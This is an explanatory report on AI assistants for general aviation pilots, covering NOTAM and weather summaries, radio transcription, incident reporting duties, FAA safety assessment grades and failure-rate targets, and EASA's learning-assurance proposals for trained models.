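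The iPad Pilot News reviewer liked all three on the Oshkosh route, but this was one route, and the review contains no count of errors against the official reports. One reader commented that PilotGPT had proposed an "ODD altitude" from Atlanta to Dallas. That would usually be wrong, since US rules generally assign westbound flights even thousands of feet (plus 500 for VFR). Pilots catch this sort of error, though, and a single anonymous comment is not enough to tell how often it happens. WxBrief's free trial covers up to 20 briefings, so a sceptical pilot can do the twenty-summary check before paying.

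Smart NOTAMs, from The Weather Company, is a similar tool for airline dispatchers and crews. According to AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit*, the software summarizes notices, lists high-priority ones first, and never removes the originals. A wrong ranking could still push a critical notice far down the list. One commenter at iPad Pilot News doubted that even 10% of pilots read every line of every notice now. That is a guess, but if it's roughly right, the fair comparison for an AI summary is with a list that pilots skim. The same commenter suggested using AI to look for critical notices the pilot has missed, which would keep the benefit without giving pilots a reason to read less.

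### Transcribing air traffic control

On November 17, 2026, ForeFlight and Archer Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, announced that they would add transcription of radio calls to ForeFlight on the iPad. Archer's Zee model, which the company trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded air traffic control, would produce the text. Zee would run on the iPad itself, without an internet connection. A provider can change a chatbot on its own servers, but ForeFlight could tie each version of Zee to an app update, though the companies haven't promised this.

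Archer claims that Zee is the first model of its kind to run on a device at the accuracy that operations demand, according to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026). The companies have released no accuracy figure to support this, and ForeFlight is still measuring how Zee performs on real recordings. The companies expect to give more details in early 2027. Ryan's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* (2026) cites separate research at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, where adapting a standard model cut its word error rate from about 80% to under 15%.

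The case for a transcript is that pilots make errors when reading back instructions, at a rate the companies put above 25% when a controller gives four or more instructions in one transmission. A transcript would help a pilot who can't remember the third of four instructions. It would help less with a garbled transmission, which is also hard for the model to transcribe. Unless the app marks doubtful words, the pilot can't tell from the text that the audio was bad.

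How the sound gets into the iPad is still an open question, and the answer could affect whether the iPad counts as a portable device. The FAA's circular on private flying treats a device as portable only if it exchanges no data with aircraft systems. An iPad that listens through a microphone or a headset would probably still qualify. A cable from the aircraft's audio panel could raise doubts, although the FAA might well decide that listening to the radio is harmless.

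### Assistants connected to the aircraft

Skyryse makes simplified flight controls and an operating system, SkyOS, for helicopters and aeroplanes, with projects on the Robinson R66 helicopter and the Cirrus SR22, a single-engine aeroplane. Its assistant, Skylar, takes data directly from the aircraft. According to AIN's *Skyryse's Skylar AI Assistant Will Simplify Pilots' Flying Activities*, Skylar monitors weather and traffic, transcribes controllers' calls, suggests readbacks, advises whether a route is safe, and proposes alternate airports. The pilot can command the aircraft to follow a controller's instruction with one swipe on a touchscreen.

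The swipe makes Skylar very different from the tablet products. If a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 3,000 feet but the transcript has 2,000, the suggested readback will also have 2,000. The controller has a chance to catch the mistake if the pilot reads it aloud. But if the pilot correctly says 3,000 from memory and then swipes to accept, the aircraft descends to 2,000, and the controller has heard nothing wrong. A safety assessment would have to consider this case, in which two checks that look independent both fail to stop the error.

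Skyryse has said that Skylar uses a "deterministic AI framework" (Ryan, *Skyryse Launches Skylar AI Flight Assistant*) and that it adds a large language model to SkyOS. Both could be true, since the company calls the AI an "orchestrator of trusted data and systems", which suggests that the language model interprets what the pilot or controller wants while conventional software does the calculations and flies the aircraft. This would be a sound design, but the interpretation would still need testing, because the conventional software would accurately carry out an instruction that the model had misunderstood. Skyryse gave no test results at the launch.

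Other companies are building systems that do more of the flying or the visual lookout. Siff describes Merlin Pilot, which its maker wants to offer first as a virtual safety pilot and later for autonomous flight, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect hazards. Neither system generates text for the pilot to read.

### Accidents, incident reports and surveys

No published investigation appears to attribute a general aviation accident to an AI assistant. This is only slightly reassuring, because most of these products are months old, investigations often take more than a year, and investigators may not be able to tell what an assistant told the pilot.

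In September 2023, a Piper PA-28 broke up in Kentucky on the night return leg of a cross-country training flight, killing the instructor and the student. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2025), established that the instructor had obtained a briefing from a commercial online source, and that the briefing contained an active warning of dangerous thunderstorms for that place and time. Had the instructor used a chatbot, investigators would have needed records of the conversation, the data the chatbot received, and the model version. EASA requires performance calculators to log their results for similar reasons, but has no matching requirement for weather summaries.

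The UK CAA's *Airspace Infringements* (2026) covers 1,136 reported cases from 2025 in which pilots entered controlled or restricted airspace without permission, and draws on more than 1,000 submissions from pilots. In many cases, the pilot had planned the flight using only a moving-map app. Some flight instructors had done no planning at all for the trip to and from the training area, and in multiple cases the pilot had not done a NOTAM briefing. The apps were conventional, but pilots who rely on one app for everything will probably rely on an AI summary in that app the same way.

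Direct evidence of chatbot errors is mostly anecdotal. In an early test, FLYING Magazine asked ChatGPT specialized aviation questions, and its answers contained common misconceptions, elementary errors and contradictions. Models have improved so much since then that the test is little guide to current ones, particularly those with live data. More recently, the FAA safety team's event page for the Chicago-area talk described ChatGPT as helpful but "occasionally seductively wrong". People have the same worry about fluent summaries, but this description is one experienced pilot's impression.

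Voluntary reports could add a lot to this. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others for fifty years (*50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026). CHIRP does similar work in Britain, and its *Small Slips, Big Lessons* includes a report on the reliability of "Flyable Conditions", a feature of the planning app SkyDemon, so pilots do sometimes report on app features. A good report can show that a kind of error happens, how the pilot came to believe it, and what exposed it. One report of a summary that omitted a runway closure would justify testing for such omissions.

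The number of reports can't give an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many summaries pilots read, and nobody knows what share of errors they report. Suppose a reporting system received 20 reports of wrong AI summaries in a year. If pilots had read a million summaries and reported every error, the error rate would be 0.002%. If they had read 100,000 and reported one error in a hundred, it would be 2%. The share of errors reported is probably lowest for omissions, because a pilot who never learns that a notice was missing can't report it. The same caution applies to a claim Archer and ForeFlight make for their transcription project, that communication breakdowns contribute to most incidents pilots report to NASA. This is a share of the reports pilots chose to file, so it can't be turned into a risk per flight.

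ForeFlight is in a better position than NASA to estimate how often its translations are wrong, because it knows how many translations its customers open and how many times they press "Report Error". Dividing the number of reports by the number of translations opened would give a minimum error rate. This would be too low by an unknown amount, but it would still be more information than anyone has now. ForeFlight could also publish the share of notices whose translations fail its checks.

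Surveys haven't caught up with AI products either. AOPA's 2021 weather survey, which predates ChatGPT, drew about 2,500 responses and found that more pilots were briefing themselves with apps and fewer were calling Flight Service, according to AVweb's *AOPA Weather Survey Shows Rising App Use*. For *General Aviation Pilots' Preflight Planning for Weather* (2025), researchers observed 39 pilots as they briefed themselves. That method would suit a study of AI briefers better than a survey would, because pilots may not accurately remember whether they opened the original reports.

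### Who has to report a fault

For installed equipment, 14 CFR 21.3 requires a company that holds a US type certificate, supplemental type certificate or technical standard order authorization to tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect that has led to one of a list of serious occurrences. The report is normally due within 24 hours after the company establishes that this has happened. The list includes fires, engine failures, flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control, and the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to correct it. European design approval holders have a similar duty to report to EASA.

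The maker of a tablet app holds no such approval, so the duty doesn't apply to it. ForeFlight, for example, doesn't have to tell the FAA about reports of wrong translations, however many it receives. Private pilots don't have to report a wrong summary either. US pilots must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, whatever the cause, but a bad translation that the pilot notices in time is neither.

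British practice is similar for the lightest aircraft. The CAA tells pilots that occurrence reporting is voluntary for aircraft outside its Part 21 design rules, including many homebuilt and vintage types, but strongly encourages them to report infringements anyway. Even where reporting is compulsory, the report comes from the pilot, and the app's part in the infringement becomes known only if the pilot mentions it. The CAA's standard causes include distraction and insufficient planning, and an infringement that began with a bad AI summary could easily be recorded as insufficient planning.

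Many private pilots don't file safety reports at all. CHIRP's *GA FEEDBACK* (2025) says that pilots outside aviation organisations may not know their reporting options, and that some find reporting to an authority intimidating.

14 CFR 21.3 lists the failures that must be reported to the FAA, which wrote the list with fires and broken parts in mind. The list would not normally cover a wrong weather summary from an approved assistant installed in an aircraft. If the FAA approves such assistants, it will have to ask for reports of these errors specifically, perhaps as a condition of approval.

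The FAA has a public page, *Safety Alerts, Charting Notices & Data Product Notices*, where it announces errors that it or its users have found in its charts and data, with the product and dates affected. App makers could publish a similar page for AI translations to warn other pilots who had read the same mistranslated notice. For now, a pilot who finds a mistranslation can press the button in the app and, with a little more effort, send a report to NASA or CHIRP.

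## How a safety assessment sets the reliability an installed assistant must show

To build a tablet assistant into the panel of a four-seat aeroplane, its maker needs a safety assessment to set how reliable the assistant must be, as makers of autopilots and electronic displays already do.

The FAA's advisory circular *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) sets out the safety assessment method for small aeroplanes. The FAA has since rewritten Part 23, and section 23.2510 now covers the safety of installed systems. The FAA explains in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) that the new Part 23 builds on the old safety requirements and raises them only for loss of control and icing.

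Applicants can now follow two safety assessment practices from ASTM International, an industry standards body. The FAA accepts both without changes in *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), in force since November 18. One of them, *Simplified Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2024), is written mainly for aeroplanes with up to six passengers and conventional systems. The FAA's circular calls a system "conventional" if its function, technology and use closely resemble those of FAA-approved equipment already in common use. A language model is unlikely to qualify, and ASTM directs applicants who don't fit the simplified practice to the full process.

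The FAA also says that its accepted standards suit traditional aeroplanes and that novel designs need separate evaluation. The maker of an AI assistant should therefore expect to negotiate the reliability figures. The 2011 circular, which the FAA still listed as active in December 2025, is the clearest public guide to what they would be.

### From functions to grades

The safety assessment starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which the applicant lists everything the system does for the pilot. An installed version of the Oshkosh assistant might display the original METAR, state the cloud ceiling in a sentence, and advise whether to continue. At this stage it doesn't matter whether a language model or a lookup table produces the ceiling, because the assessment concerns what the pilot loses if the function fails.

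For each function, the applicant then assesses what happens if the pilot loses it completely, if the main source fails but a backup works, and if it gives misleading information without warning. In the FAA's examples for light single-engine aeroplanes, losing the engine thrust display is minor, but a misleading thrust display is hazardous. Losing all altitude information is hazardous, and misleading altitude information is catastrophic. Misleading information is more dangerous because a pilot who doesn't know that an instrument has failed will keep following it.

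Next, the applicant grades each failure condition:

- **Minor:** a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan.
- **Major:** a significant loss of margin or a significant increase in workload, possibly with injuries.
- **Hazardous:** a large loss of margin, a pilot too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to an occupant other than the flight crew.
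- **Catastrophic:** multiple deaths, or the death or incapacitation of a pilot, normally with loss of the aeroplane.

The grade sets the highest acceptable failure rate per flight hour, averaged over all aeroplanes of the type, and the development assurance level (DAL). The DAL runs from A, the most rigorous, to E and sets how strictly the maker must develop and check the software and hardware. The FAA uses DALs because nobody can test complex software in every possible state, so some of the confidence in it has to come from careful development.

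The grade also determines how much analysis the applicant must do. A minor condition needs little more than an expert review of the design and installation. A hazardous one usually needs a detailed analysis that traces the possible causes and estimates their probabilities. The FAA advises applicants to get its agreement on the grades early. An applicant that assumed "minor" and later had to accept "hazardous" might need to redesign the product.

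### Gentler targets for small aeroplanes

The FAA divides small aeroplanes into four classes. The table gives the highest acceptable failure rate per flight hour and the DAL for a system that is the primary source of its function. A backup system can often have a lower DAL. The last row gives the airliner standard in *AC 25.1309-1*.

| Aeroplane | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
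| Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 10,000; C | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 1 million; C |
| Class II: typically several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 1 million; C | 1 in 10 million; C |
| Class III: typically over 6,000 lb | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 10 million; C | 1 in 100 million; B |
| Class IV: typically commuter aeroplanes | 1 in 1,000; D | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 10 million; B | 1 in 1 billion; A |
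| Airliners | May be "probable"; D | 1 in 100,000; C | 1 in 10 million; B | 1 in 1 billion; A |

The allowed rate for a catastrophic failure is a thousand times higher in a light single-engine aeroplane than in an airliner. The FAA derived the rate for light singles from accident records. They had about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that a light aeroplane has about ten possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gives one per million hours for each. Heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents per hour, so their limits are stricter.

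Because these numbers depend on the aircraft, a maker might have enough evidence to install an assistant in a Cessna 172 but far too little to install it in a business jet.

### A misreported ceiling

Suppose the Oshkosh METAR again contains OVC009, meaning an overcast layer at 900 feet, which is too low for a VFR landing, and the installed assistant fails to report it correctly.

If the assistant shows nothing, or a message that the summary is unavailable, the pilot finds the METAR another way or listens to the airport's recorded weather. This takes a little extra work, so the failure is minor.

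If the assistant says the ceiling is 9,000 feet, the pilot has no reason to look further. The applicant could still argue for a minor grade. In its examples, the FAA grades even misleading weather displays as minor, because pilots should use them only for strategic planning. But it warns applicants not to apply these examples to systems that differ from the ones described. An assistant that states the ceiling at Oshkosh comes close to telling the pilot that landing is possible, whereas a weather map leaves the pilot to judge what the weather means for the flight.

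Some circumstances make the error less dangerous. In daylight, the pilot may see the cloud and turn back. A controller would probably mention the low ceiling, but the FAA says that help from air traffic control usually doesn't count as a mitigating factor. Bad weather counts against the applicant, and this error is dangerous only in bad weather.

A grade of hazardous seems fairest if the pilot sees only the summary. The FAA doesn't grade a failure catastrophic just because it could conceivably kill everyone aboard, and many pilots would turn back. But the earlier accident figures are grim for those who continue into cloud, so an inspector could reasonably insist on a grade of catastrophic. That grade would also rule out a language model working alone, however accurate it was, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

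| What the pilot gets | Plausible grade | Highest rate in a light single | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary, with a clear message | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | D |
| Wrong ceiling beside the original METAR | Minor or major | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 hours | D or C |
| Wrong ceiling alone | Hazardous, perhaps catastrophic | 1 in 100,000 hours, perhaps 1 in 1 million | C |

Showing the original METAR can lower the grade only if the pilot can be expected to check it. The FAA lets applicants assume that pilots will do a reasonable task correctly, provided they have time and the task needs no exceptional skill. It considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so the calculation counts a reasonable check as always done. This assumption works better for checks that pilots routinely make, such as comparing two altimeters, than for checking a summary that is meant to save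 them from reading the METAR. A maker that wants this credit should have to show in trials that pilots check the original.

The original METAR also has to be the right one. If the assistant fetched the report for the wrong airport, the summary would match the METAR beside it, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Engineers call this a common mode failure and look for it whenever a safety case relies on two sources being independent.

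A better approach may be to block wrong answers, so that the pilot gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Conventional software can decode OVC009 reliably, so a run-time monitor could compare its result with the number in the model's sentence and block the sentence if they differ. Suppose the model gets one ceiling wrong in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a wrong ceiling reaches the pilot once in 100,000 hours, which is the limit for hazardous failures in a light single-engine aircraft. The other errors leave a blank, which is only a minor failure. The monitor itself would have to meet the required DAL, but the maker could develop it as conventional software. This approach works for ceilings but not for advice on whether to fly, which has no known right answer to check against.

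### How much testing proves how much

Suppose the maker tests the assistant for *n* hours and it never fails. If the true chance of failure in each hour is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that an assistant fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the maker needs about 30,000 hours without a failure. A privately owned aeroplane might fly 100 hours a year, so this would take 300 aeroplanes a year. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Showing that the assistant meets the hazardous limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, and the catastrophic limit would take about three million.

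By the same formula, a perfect score on a 1,000-question test gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3 in 1,000. If pilots ask one question per flight hour, an assistant that is wrong once every 333 hours would still have a 5% chance of passing without a mistake. The test is therefore too short to rule out an error rate three times the limit for a *minor* failure, though the model's actual rate may be far lower.

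Test questions cost much less than flight hours. Archives hold huge numbers of METARs, and conventional software can check the model's answers, so a maker could test the model on 300,000 ceilings without flying. Testing NOTAM summaries this way would be much harder, because a person has to decide what a correct summary of each notice must include.

The test questions also have to resemble the ones where a wrong answer would be dangerous in service. Suppose only one ceiling report in 20 is low enough to endanger a VFR pilot. The FAA lets applicants account for events that must combine with a failure to cause harm, so at one question per hour the maker could argue that the assistant may get one low ceiling in 5,000 wrong and still meet the limit of one dangerous error in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes about 15,000 correct answers on low ceilings. A random sample of 15,000 METARs would contain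 only about 750 of them, and even if the assistant got all 750 right, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.4%, which is 20 times too high. The maker would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

Makers of conventional software don't usually try to prove reliability this way. The failure rates mostly come from data on how often parts break, and the DAL deals with design mistakes. A trained model fits neither category well, because it doesn't wear out but may give wrong answers at a measurable rate. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose giving a machine learning function both a DAL and a maximum failure probability, which the applicant must estimate across its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. They note that EASA considers the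 estimate necessary but not sufficient and also asks for evidence about how the maker built the model, which it calls learning assurance.

Doing all the necessary tests in real flights would be impractical, so Durand and colleagues test in simulation and concentrate on cases where failures are likely or important. They demonstrated this on a system that helps aircraft land using camera images. A maker can describe a landing by distance, angle and lighting, then search systematically for combinations that cause errors. The wording of NOTAMs has no such obvious set of measurements, so it would be harder to know that the search had covered everything important. The method also assumes that the model is deterministic, and chatbots usually are not.

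### The safety continuum and the lighter route

The FAA uses the term "safety continuum" for the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. Scheduled passenger flights have the strictest standard, and experimental aircraft and small drones have looser ones. The same idea underlies the four classes of small aeroplane and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2025). For the smallest, slowest aeroplanes, if they are limited to VFR flight by day, the ASTM standard covers only systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

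In its AI roadmap, the FAA proposes using AI first in functions whose failure would be minor, then moving to more critical ones as experience builds. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also recommends starting with low-criticality or safety-enhancing systems. It adds that regulators should not hold AI to a higher standard than conventional equipment that carries the same risk. This is fair, but AI must still meet all the targets above, and a model may need more evidence than conventional software to show that it does.

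A 2016 FAA policy lets the agency approve non-required safety enhancing equipment through a simpler process than a technical standard order or a full design approval. This equipment consists of devices that no rule requires but that could help the pilot, such as angle-of-attack indicators, which warn that the wing is close to stalling. Installing the device in a particular aircraft is a separate step.

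The route suits devices whose worst failure is minor. An assistant that displays METARs and adds a short summary beside each would be a good candidate, particularly with a monitor. So would a transcript of radio calls used only as a reminder, or a warning that the forecast is below the pilot's own limits, if the pilot still checks when no warning appears. An assistant that gives a "go" recommendation, or a summary without the METAR, would be a poor candidate. Skylar's swipe seems well outside the route because an undetected error could change the aircraft's altitude.

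The maker still has to state the intended function in enough detail for the FAA to judge whether the device suits that function and the pilot's tasks. It must also show that the device doesn't interfere with required equipment or create hazards such as fire. The FAA accepts that non-required equipment, which by its own examples includes a coffee pot, may not work in all conditions. But it also requires applicants to consider erroneous behaviour in that equipment, and an assistant could mislead a pilot about the weather. Being optional doesn't lower a device's failure grade. Automatic landing systems, for example, are also optional, and their failures can be catastrophic.

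### Is the unaided pilot the right comparison?

A maker could object that all these targets compare the assistant with perfection, when the alternative is a tired pilot reading coded reports. Suppose unaided pilots misjudge a low ceiling in one briefing in 200, and pilots with the assistant do so in one in 2,000. The assistant would miss the one-in-5,000 target in the earlier example, but rejecting the assistant would leave pilots making this mistake ten times as often as they would with it.

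The FAA accepts much of this reasoning. It says that pilots' decisions cause most accidents, often because they lack a clear picture of the terrain or weather, and that better displays may dramatically reduce some types of accident. It created the four classes partly because airliner-style requirements would have made such equipment too expensive for small aeroplanes. It also cites a study of its Capstone programme, which tested new avionics in Alaska, as evidence that the gentler requirements improved safety. But Capstone's avionics were conventional, so the study supports affordable equipment in general rather than assistants that generate text.

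The best reply is that misleading information changes how pilots behave. Pilots who struggle with a coded report usually know they are unsure and can look again or call a briefer, but pilots who read a clear, wrong sentence have no reason to do either. The one-in-200 figure is also invented, and a real comparison would need measured error rates for pilots with and without the assistant.

The FAA's targets for terrain warning systems offer a reasonable compromise. These systems warn pilots who are about to fly into the ground, and they are clearly valuable even if they sometimes fail. The FAA allows them to stop working up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but undetected failures may cause them to give misleading information no more than once in 10,000. By analogy, an AI assistant could stop working fairly often if it rarely gave misleading information. A summary that leaves out a runway closure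 should count as misleading, not as a loss of function, because the pilot sees what looks like a complete answer.

The comparison should also include the tablet, because refusing an installed assistant, like tightening the rules for apps, may lead pilots to use general chatbots instead. This is a good reason to approve modest assistants quickly through the lighter route, with the original reports in view. It is a weaker reason to approve assistants that replace those reports, since a pilot may trust a summary more when it comes from certified equipment in the panel.

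## The development evidence EASA proposes for trained models

The DAL from the safety assessment determines which development records the regulator will want to see from a maker. That list is settled for conventional software. For trained models, EASA has published proposals since 2021, when Aviation Today (2021) reported on a preview of its first guidance, but the agency has not yet made any of them a rule.

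### What conventional software supplies

The established list of development evidence comes from DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that both the FAA and EASA accept for airborne software. Under it, developers trace the code back to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from, and trace those back to high-level requirements. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If every requirement has a test and some lines still never run, those lines do something the requirements don't call for.

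The amount of work depends on the DAL. At level D the developer mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements, reviews of the code against them, and tests that run every statement. Level B requires tests that take every branch both ways, and level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A, so the largest increase is from D to C. An assistant in a light single-engine aeroplane could be assigned either of those two levels, since the FAA's circular assigns D to minor failures and C to everything worse.

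Suppose one requirement is to flag any ceiling below 1,000 feet. METARs give heights in hundreds of feet, so the code needs only one comparison, raising the flag if the height is less than 10. A reviewer can find the 10, trace it to the requirement, and check that the tests cover 9 and 10.

### The same function as a small network

A small neural network can do the same job. It takes the height from the METAR, *x*, and works out three numbers:

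- *a* = 0.6*x* − 1.8, or zero if that is negative
- *b* = 4.8 − 0.3*x*, or zero if that is negative
- score = 1.2*b* − 0.9*a* + 1.17

The network raises the flag if the score is above zero. For OVC009, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 2.1, which gives a score of 0.45, so the flag goes up. For OVC010, the score is −0.45, so the flag stays down. The network is right for every possible height.

None of its seven numbers is 10, though. No low-level requirement could explain why the first number is 0.6 rather than 0.7, because training would adjust all seven together and many other sets would work equally well. With seven numbers, school algebra is enough to find the height at which the score crosses zero (9.5). Nobody can do that algebra for a speech model with millions of weights or a large language model with billions.

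Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. Two tests, at heights of 2 and 20, run every statement in the network and take every branch both ways, which would satisfy level B. If an engineer then rounded the seven numbers to the nearest half to save memory, both tests would still pass, but OVC009 would score −1 and the pilot would get no warning of a 900-foot ceiling. The same two tests would also miss a typing error in the conventional code, such as an 8 in place of the 10, but the reviewer can see that error by reading the code.

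The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE's joint committee on AI in aviation, describe the detailed design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's substitute for tracing is learning assurance, which it set out in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. Learning assurance is the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the result meets its requirements and works on new data. It applies to the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the trained model plus the conventional software that prepares its input and handles its output. DO-178C still covers the rest of the system.

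Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA uses a W for trained models because developers verify the model twice, first as a model and then as software running on the aircraft's hardware.

A radio transcriber, for example, can be a frozen model trained on recordings paired with correct transcripts. This is supervised learning, the kind of training Issue 02 covers in most depth. Generative models are currently outside the scope of Issue 02.

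The work starts with requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole system (perhaps any light aeroplane under US air traffic control) from the more detailed ODD of the constituent. The transcriber's ODD would set ranges for signal strength, cabin noise, accent, speaking speed and type of control facility. Some ranges depend on others, since a cabin is noisier at climb power than in a descent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls these declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. As the essay explains, nobody can show which rule produced a given output, but the maker can show that the system produced it within the conditions it was built for.

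The next step is data management, in which the maker documents where each recording came from, who transcribed it and under what instructions, and which recordings it used for training, tuning and the final test. Transcript quality limits every later step. If the transcribers got one altitude in 500 wrong, no test against those transcripts could show that the model has a lower error rate.

The training records should let another team understand and repeat the work. They include the choice of model, the settings, and the cost function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. The cost function matters especially here because ordinary speech training treats a missed "good morning" much like a "two thousand" heard as "three thousand", although the second mistake can put an aeroplane at the wrong altitude.

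The developers then verify the trained model on the test recordings they set aside. They need results for each part of the ODD and for each kind of error that matters, rather than a single average.

In the next step, implementation, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often by storing its weights less precisely. As the rounded network above shows, they have to repeat the tests on the converted version, because that is the one the aircraft will use.

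Finally, people who did not develop the model check the data and the learning, and the maker tests the finished system against its original requirements. Independence matters a lot for test data, because a team that tests many versions on the same questions can get a perfect score by chance. By the arithmetic in the previous section, an assistant that is wrong once in 333 answers has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 questions. If a team tried 20 equally flawed versions on those questions, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be about 64%, assuming their errors were independent.

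### Four things the evidence has to show

**Completeness** means that the data cover the whole ODD. Suppose the transcriber's ODD has six groups of accents, four levels of cabin noise, four of signal quality, five types of facility and four speaking speeds, for a total of 1,920 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the model garbles no more than 1% of transmissions in each combination would take about 300 perfect transcripts per combination, or 576,000 in all. Testers often cover only every pair of conditions, which needs a few dozen recordings but can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. The evidence of completeness is a count of the data in each part of the ODD, with a reason for any gaps.

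**Representativeness** means that the mix of conditions in the data resembles the mix in service. Suppose a model gets altitudes wrong in 2% of noisy transmissions and 0.2% of clear ones. If only one test recording in 100 is noisy, the measured error rate is about 0.22%. In old training aircraft where half the transmissions are noisy, the actual rate would be 1.1%, five times as high. Archer's 100,000 hours of recordings for Zee could be an excellent basis for a transcriber in light aircraft, but a poor one if most came from good receivers on the ground. The maker needs to compare the data with recordings from the aircraft it intends to serve.

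Adding rare cases to a dataset makes its coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) more complete but its overall mix of cases less representative of real operations. This is another reason to report results separately for each condition.

**Generalisation** means performing as well on new data as on the training data. Issue 02 includes an objective on generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model could do in service. In a simple version of such a bound, the model's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on *n* training examples by no more than

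√((ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

with 95% confidence, where *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced. If each weight takes one of 256 values, ln *H* is about 5.5 times the number of weights. With 100,000 training examples, the limit for the seven-number network is 1.4 percentage points. For a network with 1,000 weights it is 17 points. A speech model with 100 million weights, trained on 100,000 hours of nonstop five-second transmissions, gets a limit of 196 points, which is meaningless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Mathematicians have sharper bounds, but they are still a long way from proving error rates like one in 10,000 for large networks.

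A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the formula no longer depends on the number of weights. With 100,000 test transmissions, the true error rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured one, and the bound is tighter still if the model makes no errors. The bound holds only if nobody used the test data in development and the data resemble what the model will receive in service, so evidence that the model generalises is only as strong as the evidence that the test data are representative.

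**Robustness** means that small or unusual changes in the input don't cause large errors. For the transcriber, testers could gradually add engine noise until the transcripts fail, and include cases where two people transmit at once. The best response to an unreadable transmission is probably a message saying that it is unreadable. Mathematical tools can prove that no input within a given range changes a small network's answer, but they are hard to apply to large networks.

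EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how to show these properties in practice. Its test cases included speech recognition for air traffic control. In Issue 02, EASA said it would use MLEAP's results to complete its suggested means of compliance. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says the project addressed practical methods and tools for all four properties, and calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable. The paper doesn't report a method that proves any of the properties for a large model. The arithmetic above suggests that bounds calculated from the training data alone won't prove them, and that makers will have to rely mainly on well-chosen tests.

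### How much the assistant does, and how bad its errors are

Issue 02 grades AI by how the system and the person share decisions and actions. At Level 1 the person makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A systems improve what the person perceives or understands, and Level 1B systems help the person choose. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the person reach their goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration (2B), the two share a goal and can change who does what as they work. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person safeguarding it (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). EASA's 2026 paper adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with the user or being linked to a decision.

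A radio transcript or a weather summary is therefore Level 1A, and advice on whether to fly is Level 1B. Skylar's swipe looks like Level 2A, because the pilot no longer carries out the action. Software that sorts NOTAMs into categories in the background may not qualify as Level 0, because if the pilot filters the list by category, the sorting affects what he or she knows before deciding to fly.

EASA sets the depth of evidence by both AI level and DAL, because the AI level doesn't measure danger. A Level 1A summary that turns 900 feet into 9,000 could kill someone, while a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature probably couldn't. Whatever the level, the applicant must do a full analysis that includes safety, security and ethics.

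Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised models only up to DAL C, and models trained on unlabelled data only at DAL D, because it lacks ready means of compliance for some of the harder objectives. The DAL C limit might not exclude any function in a light single, because the FAA's circular asks for only DAL C there even when a failure would be catastrophic. In a commuter aeroplane, the limit would keep trained models out of any function whose failure would be hazardous, because those functions require DAL B.

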